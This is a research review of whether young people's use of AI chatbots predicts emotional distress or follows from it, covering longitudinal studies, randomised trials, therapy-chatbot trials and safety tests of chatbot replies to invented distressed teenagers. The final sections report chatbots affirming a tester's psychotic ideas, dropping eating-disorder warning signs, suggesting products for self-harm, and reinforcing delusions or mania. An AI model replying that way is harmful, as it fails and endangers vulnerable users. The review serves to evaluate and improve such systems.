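People drop out of long studies, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, but only 439 answered again about 12 months later. Most of the others had left Prolific, the website where the team had recruited them. Other things being equal, people were more likely to return if they had been less happy at the start and had used the chatbots less intensively.

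Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people in the first wave and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second. Those who returned tended to be less happy from the start, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean that people became less satisfied. The researchers corrected their models for dropout using everyone's first-wave data. This correction can't fully account for things that happened afterwards, such as heavy users leaving because they had become depressed, or because they had made friends and lost interest.

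Adjusting for earlier distress also doesn't remove a confounder whose effects are still developing. For example, a boy might be asking a chatbot about his parents' quarrels at the time of the first survey but become depressed only after they separate. His chatbot use would come before his depression in the data, although the trouble at home led to both.

Lasting differences between people can create a false result too. Imagine that chatbots have no effect on distress and distress has no effect on chatbot use. Some teenagers are more prone to distress than others, year after year. Some are more inclined to confide in a machine, and the two tendencies often go together. Suppose use and distress correlate at 0.30 both within a wave and from one wave to the next, and each correlates at 0.60 with itself a year later. The model then gives, in both directions,

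(0.30 − 0.60 × 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.13

A single measurement of distress doesn't fully capture how distressed someone usually is. Chatbot use gives more information about this, so it can predict later distress without affecting it. Most published coefficients for chatbot use are about as large as this would produce, or smaller.

A *random-intercept* cross-lagged model is designed to separate lasting differences between people from changes within a person. It estimates each person's usual level and is used to test, for example, whether a girl who used chatbots more than was usual for her in the autumn was more distressed than was usual for her in the spring. This requires at least three waves of data. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, tried the method on three waves from China, but the model did not converge, meaning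 the software never settled on a stable set of estimates. Hu suggests that three waves may have contained too little information for such a complicated model. The published results therefore come from an ordinary cross-lagged model, which can't separate the two.

Long gaps between surveys can also hide short-lived effects. If a bad conversation with a chatbot lowers someone's mood for a week, a survey 12 months later will probably miss it.

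### Whether chatbot use predicts later distress

Participants in Zhang's study were 18 to 90 years old, with an average age of 30. All had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. The researchers measured how intensively people used it (for example, how long they spent on it each day and whether it was part of their routine), whether they used it for companionship, and how freely they shared personal matters with it. They measured well-being by averaging six answers about satisfaction with life, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support.

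None of the three measures of use at the start directly predicted well-being a year later to a statistically significant degree. The coefficients were −0.03 for intensity and companionship and −0.04 for disclosure, while earlier well-being predicted later well-being at about 0.75. However, these small figures leave out part of any effect, because the model also adjusts for chatbot use at follow-up. If early heavy use led to later heavy use, and that lowered well-being, the adjustment would hide it. Adding this route back for intensity gives

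−0.03 + 0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.06

The link between early and later intensity is 0.42, and the link between later intensity and later well-being is −0.08. The total is still small and could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the direct part alone runs from −0.13 to 0.06.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sustained use predicts lower well-being, based mainly on the −0.08 association between later use and later well-being. But they measured both in the same survey, so, as with a one-off survey, it is unclear which came first. For example, someone who lost a job in month eight could have become unhappy and then started talking to Character.AI every night.

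The researchers also propose that chatbots take the place of time with other people. At follow-up, more intensive users spent less time with people in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). But the researchers asked about time with people only at follow-up, so it is unclear whether heavy users had started to see less of others or had always seen little of them.

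To test how much the timing of their measurements mattered, the researchers simulated levels of chatbot use at points between the two surveys. Higher use was linked to lower well-being throughout, but the link weakened as the simulated levels came closer to those from the first survey. An effect that fades within months would produce this pattern, and so would unhappy people turning to chatbots later in the year.

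A larger study provides more direct evidence that social use of chatbots comes before loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. The participants were in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia and were surveyed four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness when the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, but chatbot use was not a significant predictor when they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection.

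A single question can detect a recent change that a broad scale averages out, but the answer depends more on how someone feels that day. The study was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* adds that the researchers only observed people's ordinary chatbot use and relied on self-reports.

Hu surveyed 1,200 students at four vocational colleges three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart. The students were 17 to 24 years old, with an average age of 19, and all had used at least one AI chat tool, such as ChatGPT, Doubao or DeepSeek, in the three months before the study. Hu asked how supported they felt by these tools, with statements such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for."

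| Earlier measure | Later measure | First to second wave | Second to third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from chatbots | Loneliness | −0.043 (not significant) | −0.166 |
| Support from chatbots | Social anxiety | 0.161 | 0.158 |
| Social anxiety | Loneliness | 0.198 | 0.232 |

In the second interval, students who felt more supported by chatbots were less lonely eight weeks later than students who had been equally lonely before. A difference of one standard deviation in support went with about 0.9 points less loneliness, on a scale from 8 to 32. In both intervals, though, students who felt more supported were later more anxious about dealing with people, and social anxiety predicted more loneliness. Multiplying the two steps gives the size of this indirect route:

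0.161 × 0.232 ≈ 0.04

That is much smaller than the direct link with lower loneliness in the second interval, so these figures don't suggest that chatbot support made students lonelier overall. But the lower loneliness appeared mainly among students who already had good support from family and friends (coefficient −0.287). Hu found no clear benefit for students with little such support (−0.023, not significant), who might have the most reason to confide in a chatbot.

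Hu's study deserves less weight than its size suggests. It measured how supported students felt, not how much they used chatbots for support. Whole classes filled in the questionnaires together, but the data no longer identify each student's class. Hu therefore couldn't account for similarities between classmates, and the results probably look more precise than they are. Hu also changed the model after the original fitted the data poorly.

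Some of the depression figures are also hard to reconcile. The average scores in the second and third waves were almost the same (12.39 and 12.45), and so was the spread. Yet Hu reports that 55.0% of students scored 10 or more in the second wave and 72.9% in the third. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about three-quarters of students would have scored 10 or more in each wave. Because Hu adjusted for depression in the main model, an error in these scores could affect the other results.

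### Whether distress predicts later chatbot use

There are fewer results on whether people with emotional problems go on to use chatbots more, partly because researchers haven't always looked for this. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people with lower well-being went on to use Character.AI more. Hu's model included paths in this direction, but the main text gives no figures for them.

Folk and Dunn examined both directions. With the broader measure, people who felt less socially connected later increased their social use of chatbots. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that people find this "very intuitive". She considers it more surprising, and more important, that turning to AI for companionship may then make loneliness worse. If both results hold up, they would fit a loop in which lonely people seek out chatbots and become somewhat lonelier. But the loop is less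 certain because the two results came from different measures.

Among adolescents, the evidence suggests that distress comes before dependence on AI. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology Panic—is AI Dependence Bad for Mental Health?*, surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Their average age was about 13, as in the Ontario study. Adolescents with more anxiety and depression in the first survey were more likely to be dependent on AI in the second. AI dependence in the first survey did not predict later anxiety or depression.

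The researchers also asked why the adolescents used AI. Using it to escape problems or for social reasons helped explain the path from poor mental health to dependence, while using it for entertainment or practical tasks did not. This fits the idea that distress leads specifically to emotional use.

However, being dependent on a chatbot is different from having asked one for advice. Most affective users in Ontario are probably not dependent on AI, and a student can confide in a chatbot now and then without losing control of their use. The study also came out in 2024, so its data are from a time when fewer adolescents used chatbots and the chatbots were less capable. A harmful effect of today's chatbots could have been absent or weaker then.

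Anne Maheux told NPR in October 2026 that preliminary data from other researchers suggest the link between chatbot use and emotional problems might go both ways. Children with worse mental health seek out AI, she said, and using it "may be exacerbating those mental health challenges instead of helping". Her own team at the University of North Carolina had studied middle school students in one state who used chatbots for companionship, and NPR said the study would be published soon.

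A year earlier, UNC's *Psychology researcher talks about teens and generative AI* (2025) reported that Maheux's team was launching a longitudinal study of how digital risks affect different children. The middle school study may or may not be part of that project. If it surveyed the students only once, it will have the same limits as the Ontario study, but if it followed them over time, it could provide some of the first evidence from young adolescents who grew up with current chatbots.

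### Which direction has more support

| Source | People | Timing | Does use predict later distress? | Does distress predict later use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 US adults using Character.AI | Two waves, about 12 months apart | No significant direct link with well-being (−0.03 to −0.04) | Not tested |
| Folk and Dunn | Over 2,000 adults in four countries | Four waves over 12 months | Yes for a single loneliness question, no for a broader measure | Yes, for the broader measure |
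| Hu | 1,200 Chinese students aged 17–24 | Three waves, about 8 weeks apart | Less loneliness in one interval (−0.166), more social anxiety in both (about 0.16) | No figures in the main text |
| Huang and colleagues | 3,843 adolescents, about 13 on average | Two waves | No | Yes, for dependence on AI |

The evidence that distress leads to chatbot use is somewhat stronger than the evidence that chatbot use leads to distress. Only two studies report on the first link, one in adults and one in adolescents, and both found it. Results for the second are small, inconsistent and dependent on the questionnaire used. Neither of the two studies that found the first link rules out a confounder that develops over time.

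The results also depend on age and on the kind of chatbot. The best evidence that chatbot use may increase loneliness comes from adults who use chatbots socially, whichever product they choose. Zhang's results apply to adults who use a companion chatbot. Hu's students mostly used general-purpose chatbots, as Ontario students probably do, but only the youngest were school-aged. Huang and colleagues' participants were the closest in age to Ontario students, but the study measured dependence. None of these studies followed children who had just started asking a chatbot for emotional support and compared them with similar children who had not.

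Results may differ in schoolchildren. A 13-year-old has to see classmates every day, so a chatbot may displace less human contact than it would for an adult who lives alone. But she is still learning to handle quarrels and awkward conversations. If chatbots reduce that practice, the effect could be larger than in adults and might take years to appear. Hu's finding on social anxiety is consistent with that concern, though it may only mean that socially anxious students find more comfort in chatbots.

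Even a small coefficient could matter for the Ontario result. Take the −0.06 from Zhang's study and suppose, for the sake of argument, that it is a real effect and applies equally to the Ontario students. It describes a difference of one standard deviation in use. When 21% of students are users and the rest are not, the difference between a user and a non-user is about two and a half standard deviations, so users would end up more distressed by

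0.06 ÷ √(0.21 × 0.79) ≈ 0.15 standard deviations

The raw gap in Ontario was about 0.75 standard deviations, and the adjusted gap, calculated the same way, was about 0.2. An effect this small could explain much of the adjusted gap but would leave most of the raw gap unexplained. The studies are too imprecise to distinguish such an effect from no effect.

The Ontario project could test this with its own students. If the school boards keep the AI questions in the rounds planned for 2027 and 2028, students who take part in every round will have answered them three times, the minimum for a random-intercept model. Hu's experience suggests that a fourth round would be useful.

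## Experiments that assign people to use a chatbot

Studies that follow people over time can't rule out hidden confounders, so several teams have run randomised experiments, almost entirely with adults. They differ in what they randomised, though, and most also report correlations between things that participants chose for themselves.

### Voice, warmth and topic

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report how loneliness and dependence changed in the 28-day ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The 981 participants were 40 years old on average, and about half had full-time jobs. All agreed to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with a kind of topic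 (personal, non-personal or anything they liked). One of the personal prompts was "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life."

Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people (a coefficient of −0.02 for each). Because everyone used ChatGPT, these changes could equally have come from holidays or the time of year.

The differences between conditions were also tiny. People assigned personal topics ended up lonelier than people who could choose any topic, by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The standard deviation on that scale was 0.77 points, so the difference is no more than about 0.04 standard deviations. The personal-topic group was slightly less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). The researchers made many such comparisons, so a few results of this size could be due to chance.

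Both voices seemed to leave people a little less lonely and less dependent than text did. However, Fang's team adjusted these comparisons for time spent with the chatbot, which itself depended on the version. People spent 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. If an expressive voice keeps people talking for longer, and longer talks are bad for them, the adjustment hides that harm. The same over-adjustment problem arose with loneliness in the Ontario study.

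Among people with the same scores at the start, those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end (0.03), socialised less (−0.05) and were more dependent on it (0.10). This is the result closest to the Ontario finding, but it is only a correlation, because participants largely chose how long to use it, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger British experiment that varied how friendly the chatbot was. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and tried to build a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version and to either emotional or political topics. These participants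 chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and came back a month later.

Four weeks of chatbot use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. Psychosocial health was slightly worse after emotional conversations than after political ones, by about 0.06 standard deviations. That difference, if real, is less than a third of the adjusted gap in Ontario, which was about 0.2. Both groups used a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show how either would have fared without one.

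Users' attachment to the chatbot changed more than their health did. On a scale from 0 to 100, users of the warmer versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended than users of the colder ones. People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice. The warm versions became less appealing over time. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits that people keep wanting to repeat while enjoying them less.

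### Chatbots compared with word games, ordinary life and other people

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recruited 183 adults aged 18 to 72 online and randomly assigned them to do one of two tasks for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. One group chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot. The other had no chatbot to talk to and played word games such as Wordle. The 155 people who finished the study did their task on more than six days a week.

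The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (satisfaction with friendships, family and community) or in how they thought the task had affected their relationships. A trial this small can miss a lot, though. With 78 chatbot users and 77 players, the smallest difference it had an 80% chance of detecting was roughly

2.8 × √(1/78 + 1/77) ≈ 0.45 standard deviations

An effect on these measures as large as Ontario's raw gap of 0.75 would very probably have shown up. An effect the size of the adjusted gap would probably have been missed, since detecting it would take nearly 400 people in each group.

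One difference was that the Replika group scored higher on a "desire to socially connect" after one week (1.95 against 1.46, on a scale from 1 to 5) and after two, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as wanting contact with other people. But participants were asked whether they wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and a person who feels short of support would also score higher.

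People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their social lives, mostly for the better. This is only a correlation, because people weren't randomly assigned to see it that way. Among the adults who answered a follow-up four weeks after the three-week trial, 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting with the companion chatbot, while 62% of the other group had kept playing the word games.

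*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing affective use. For five weeks, 89 people used ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi for at least ten minutes a day to talk about topics such as personal struggles, stress or awkward social situations. Another 60 used AI as they normally would. The researchers balanced the groups by gender, AI use and mental health conditions. They sought out lonely people, and 57% of the active group reported a mental health condition, so these participants probably resembled the distressed students in Ontario more than participants in the other trials did.

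Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more in the active group, though the confidence interval runs from 2 to 64. By the end, 36 of the 89 agreed that they felt attached. One wrote of ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night." Dependence on AI rose no more in the active group than in the comparison group, and neither group thought AI had reduced their time with friends and family.

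The weekly surveys mainly covered people's views of AI and did not track depression or anxiety. In the exit survey, participants rated whether AI use had made their mental health problems worse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. The active group averaged 1.57 and the comparison group 1.22. Most people in both groups disagreed, but the active group disagreed somewhat less strongly. About a quarter of participants had dropped out before the exit survey, and those who felt worse may have been more likely to leave.

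In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and their colleagues compared texting a chatbot with texting another person, which may be a lonely student's alternative. They studied 296 students in their first semester of university. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence a day about their lives. The researchers had instructed Sam to listen, validate feelings and show care.

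Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026), a statement from the University of British Columbia, where Li works. Students who texted Sam did no better than those who kept the one-sentence diary. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that students felt less negative immediately after talking to Sam, but the relief didn't build up over the two weeks. Sam's messages were more empathetic than the students', but Sam couldn't invite anyone to a study group or be a friend who needed support in return. A third of the students who texted each other swapped contact details at the end.

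The comparison somewhat favoured the human partners, because participants had briefly met them in the laboratory first. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, also points out that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. In De Freitas's earlier experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger did. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up, much as with Sam. Both sets of results fit the surveys in which young people reported short-term comfort. They also suggest that a student who texts Sam instead of a classmate may miss out on a friend, even if Sam does the student no harm.

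### Choosing a chatbot and being given one

Participants in these trials were assigned a chatbot whether or not they wanted one, whereas the Ontario students chose to use one. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether that choice matters. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their preference. The final analysis covered 944 people, 529 of whom talked to ChatGPT or Claude.

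Participants rated the AI's support as better than a person's only if they had chosen AI. Trials that assign everyone a chatbot may therefore understate how much comfort willing users get. A teenager who wants to talk to a person but uses a chatbot because nobody is awake may get less comfort from it than willing users do.

Talking to the AI also made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had wanted a person. Shi and colleagues found that preferences also moved towards AI and away from people in the 28-day ChatGPT trial, but only when conversations turned personal. This shift could be one step in a loop between distress and chatbot use, but people who prefer a chatbot don't necessarily see less of their friends, and the five-minute experiments asked about preferences straight afterwards.

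| Source | People | What the researchers assigned | Length | Result for loneliness or wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Text or voice; type of topic | 28 days | Differences of about 0.05 standard deviations or less in loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Warmth of the chatbot; emotional or political topics | 4 weeks | No discernible benefit; slightly worse with emotional topics |
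| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | Replika or word games | 21 days | No significant difference |
| Chandra and colleagues | 149 people, many with mental health conditions | Emotional use of AI or usual use | 5 weeks | Symptoms not tracked; attachment to AI rose |
| *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* | 296 first-semester students | Chatbot, fellow student or diary | 2 weeks | Chatbot no better than diary; fellow student better than both |

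None of these trials found clear harm. At least some of them should have if chatbot use quickly caused distress on the scale of the raw Ontario gap. The results fit other explanations for the link, such as distressed people seeking out chatbots, but they don't rule out an effect that is small, slow, or confined to certain people.

### How adolescents react to a warmer chatbot

For the experiment in *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 pairs of American parents and adolescents. The adolescents were 11 to 15, about the same age as the average Ontario student. Each parent and adolescent read two conversations, in random order, in which a student tells a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In the *relational* version, the chatbot says that it cares about the student and will always be there to listen. In the *transparent* version, it is also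 kind, but it mentions that AI has no feelings and talks about what students in general experience. In both versions, it encourages the student to speak to the group.

Among adolescents who preferred one chatbot or liked both equally, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one, and 19.4% liked both equally. These percentages exclude 27 adolescents who wanted to talk to neither chatbot and four who weren't sure. Including them, about 60% preferred the relational chatbot. Parents were more cautious, with 53.4% preferring the relational chatbot for their child and 28.8% the transparent one.

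The adolescents also felt emotionally closer to the relational chatbot (3.62 against 2.83 out of 5) and trusted it more (3.95 against 3.64), but did not find it significantly more helpful. Because everyone read both versions in random order, the difference in style probably caused the differences in ratings.

Experiments can't test the link with distress in the same way, because researchers can't assign children to be anxious. The table gives average scores on scales where a reference population has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

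| | Preferred relational | Preferred transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Quality of family relationships | 46.6 | 51.9 |

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot were more anxious and stressed, and their parents reported poorer family relationships. Their peer relationships were also poorer than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Parent-reported depressive symptoms did not differ significantly. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent version, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

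The children only read the conversations, so the chatbots in the experiment can't have caused their anxiety. Earlier chatbot use might have, since 94% had used a chatbot and 58% had used a companion app, but the pattern remained when Kim and colleagues adjusted for this. A simpler explanation is that anxious children, and those who get on less well with their families, are more drawn to a chatbot that says it cares. That supports the idea that distress leads to affective use, and it suggests that the warmest chatbots may attract the children with the most problems. The experiment can't show whether talking to one would help or harm them.

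### Trials of chatbots built for mental health

Results are more encouraging for chatbots designed to improve mental health. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an app called Flourish on 486 students at three American colleges. They randomly assigned students to get the app for six weeks or go on a waiting list. The app asks students how they feel, has them chat briefly with a chatbot called Sunnie, and then suggests an activity, such as writing down three good things or complimenting someone.

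By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations, which means the average app user scored higher than about 63% of the comparison group. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among app users. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings, which are the outcomes closest to the emotional problems in the Ontario study.

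The gains are somewhat uncertain. The main results cover eleven outcomes, and most of the significant ones have p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. A strict correction for eleven tests would require a p-value below about 0.005, which none of the trends reaches. Students on the waiting list also knew they were getting nothing, so some of the difference may reflect the app users' expectations. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares. The three who ran recruitment and data collection had no such ties.

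While Flourish is meant to keep healthy students well, other chatbots treat symptoms, often with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants and found that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). Across eight trials, they had practically no effect on anxiety (0.03). *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises another analysis, which pooled 18 trials and found a smaller benefit for depression (0.26) but also some benefit for anxiety (0.19). Most of those trials lasted eight weeks or less, and many compared the chatbot with a waiting list, a book or no treatment.

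Some purpose-built chatbots deal with problems that teenagers also take to ChatGPT, such as break-ups. In a 2026 trial, *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, adults had a single session with a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a break-up. The session reduced their distress compared with only filling in questionnaires.

These trials don't show that a teenager would get the same benefits from confiding in a general-purpose chatbot, because they tested particular exercises as well as conversation. Cachia and colleagues suspect that Flourish reduced loneliness partly by encouraging students to do things with other people. ChatGPT may suggest that too, but it will also keep discussing the same problem for as long as the user likes. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and assessed different types of chatbot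 separately for this reason. It found the best evidence of short-term relief for therapeutic chatbots, while evidence that companion chatbots produce lasting reductions in loneliness was still emerging.

A direct comparison would show how much the design matters. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) made one in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. But this was a pilot, and with about 60 people per group it could reliably detect only differences of around half a standard deviation or more. Most therapy chatbots have smaller effects than that, even compared with a waiting list.

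### Why results in adults don't clear chatbots for distressed children

An average can hide harm to a few. Suppose that one participant in ten is vulnerable, that a chatbot makes those people worse by half a standard deviation, and that it does nothing to the rest. The average effect is then

0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 standard deviations

A trial would need more than 6,000 people in each group to detect that reliably, and all of these were much smaller. If the chatbot also helped some participants, the average effect could be zero.

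Researchers can analyse vulnerable participants separately, but this leaves very small groups. Guingrich and Graziano identified 31 Replika users with more mental health conditions, more loneliness and lower self-esteem than the rest. These users reported no greater effect on their social lives than the other 47 did, which is mildly reassuring, but a comparison this small would miss anything but a large difference. Fang and colleagues found a hint of a greater effect among people who socialised little to begin with, for whom discussing personal topics led to even less socialising (−0.04).

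The assigned conversations also differed from those young people start on their own. Reflecting on gratitude for five minutes after work is not much like turning to ChatGPT late at night after a fight with a friend. Four weeks is too short to show any effect on how children learn to handle friendships.

Loneliness scores can also miss the consequences of a single piece of advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. If a chatbot persuades a girl to stop speaking to her best friend, the damage depends on that one conversation rather than on her daily minutes in the app.

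### Trials with minors

None of these trials assigned schoolchildren to confide in a chatbot and then measured their emotional problems. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* also notes that research on consumer chatbots, mood and anxiety has mainly involved adults. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) comes slightly closer, with 90 participants aged 17 to 24. It compared an ordinary language model with a chatbot tailored to young people who look after a relative or friend. But participants rated the conversation rather than their mental health, and few can have been under 18.

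This gap exists largely for ethical reasons. Researchers who suspect that a chatbot could worsen children's depression can't simply assign depressed children to use it. They would have to watch for messages about self-harm and step in, which would protect the children but change what is being tested, since much of a chatbot's appeal is that nobody else is reading. Chandra and colleagues repeatedly reminded even their adult participants that researchers could read the conversations.

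Another difficulty is that a trial requiring parental consent would tend to miss teenagers who hide from their parents that they ask chatbots for mental health advice, since they are unlikely to ask for permission to take part. Most young people in RAND's survey who had asked a chatbot for such advice had told nobody. Researchers also could not easily stop a comparison group from using ChatGPT on their own phones.

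Less risky designs exist. In the study by Kim and colleagues, parents consented, the children agreed, and nobody had to confide anything. Researchers could also recruit teenagers who already confide in chatbots and randomly offer half of them something unlikely to hurt, such as regular contact with a trained peer or a version of the chatbot that encourages them to talk to someone they trust. If that group's emotional problems eased, it would show that the offer helped, but not that the chatbot had caused the problems, because extra human support might help a distressed teenager whatever the cause. To test the chatbot itself, researchers could ask a random half to stop confiding in it for a few weeks, but only if they made sure those teenagers had someone else to turn to.

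## Chatbot replies to young people in distress and reports of individual harm

Since researchers can't ethically assign distressed children to confide in a chatbot, some pose as distressed children themselves and see how it replies.

### Conversations with invented teenagers

In 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab spent four months testing chatbots' mental health support (Klein, *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, 2025). Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) covers ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI. The testers used teen accounts, with parental controls where available. Claude had no teen version because Anthropic requires its users to be adults.

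The psychiatrists used their experience with patients to write scenarios about 13 conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. In some tests, the researchers sent a single explicit message. In others, they held long conversations in which the symptoms came out gradually and indirectly. They judged whether the chatbot noticed that the person might be in danger and took reasonable steps, such as urging the person to tell a trusted adult.

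All four chatbots handled single, explicit messages about suicide better than earlier versions had. They generally expressed concern, gave a crisis line number and encouraged the tester to talk to someone.

The chatbots did much worse in long conversations. One tester described symptoms of psychosis to Gemini and then mentioned having made a tool that could predict the future. Gemini called this "incredibly intriguing" and asked how the tool worked. In another conversation, Meta AI recognised signs of an eating disorder but dropped the subject when the tester blamed an upset stomach. Replies also depended on the tester's wording: Klein reports that ChatGPT directed a tester who mentioned self-cutting to mental health resources, but suggested three pharmacy products to one who wrote about "scratching" to cope.

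Claude was better at connecting scattered hints. When a tester described a series of impulsive decisions, it urged them more and more insistently to talk to a counsellor or parent. But it treated another report, of pain after eating, as a digestive problem, while the assessors saw warning signs of an eating disorder.

Common Sense Media and the Stanford psychiatrists recommended that teenagers not use chatbots for mental health advice or emotional support at all. Their tests don't justify a recommendation that broad, because the tests did not measure what happens to teenagers who use chatbots or whether those teenagers follow advice to seek help. A flawed reply could be better than nothing for a teenager who would otherwise tell nobody, or it could delay a conversation with a parent.

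Meta told Klein that the tests took place before it introduced important updates. OpenAI objected that the assessment didn't reflect safeguards such as break reminders and alerts to parents. Common Sense Media had left parental alerts out of that assessment but tested them a year later.

The results of such tests depend heavily on what the testers ask. In August 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as three 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. More than half of 1,200 prompts produced harmful content, according to The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help*. But *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) reports that each invented teenager had 20 set prompts, so the researchers presumably sent each of the 60 prompts about 20 times. Because the researchers chose these prompts, the share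 of harmful replies in teenagers' ordinary conversations could be far lower.

### What newer models do better

Newer models handle obvious crises much better than older ones. In August 2026, the American non-profit Transluce published an evaluation of 77 AI model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 157 invented users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and used automated judges to score the replies. The evaluation was not specifically about teenagers.

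The recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed people to human help more often than older ones. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining problems arose when users presented their situation as a practical task. For example, recent models would still help write a story about suicide when details suggested the user was the main character.

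Students answered the Ontario survey between May 2025 and March 2026, so many of those who confided in a chatbot probably got replies from the older models. If bad replies caused much of the link with emotional problems, that link should be weaker among students who have only used newer models. If distressed students were just more likely to seek out a chatbot, there is less reason to expect this difference.

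*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) examined what models do after they recognise a crisis. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages for 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they also revised an AI-drafted list of what a good reply should contain. Three AI judges checked the replies of 25 models against these lists. The best model met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%, mostly because it often failed to recognise the crisis. Meta AI was running on a Llama 4 model when Common Sense Media tested it in 2025.

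In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one recommended step towards help, such as naming a particular crisis service. Most of these conversations still included some useful guidance. When Rein and colleagues examined 200 of them, only 5.5% offered no route to human help. As a share of all the conversations in which models recognised the crisis, that is

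0.353 × 0.055 ≈ 2%

The models scored almost the same with users under 18 (70.7%) as with adults (71.0%). However, the criteria didn't cover the different kinds of help a minor may need, so the scores don't measure whether the replies were suitable for minors.

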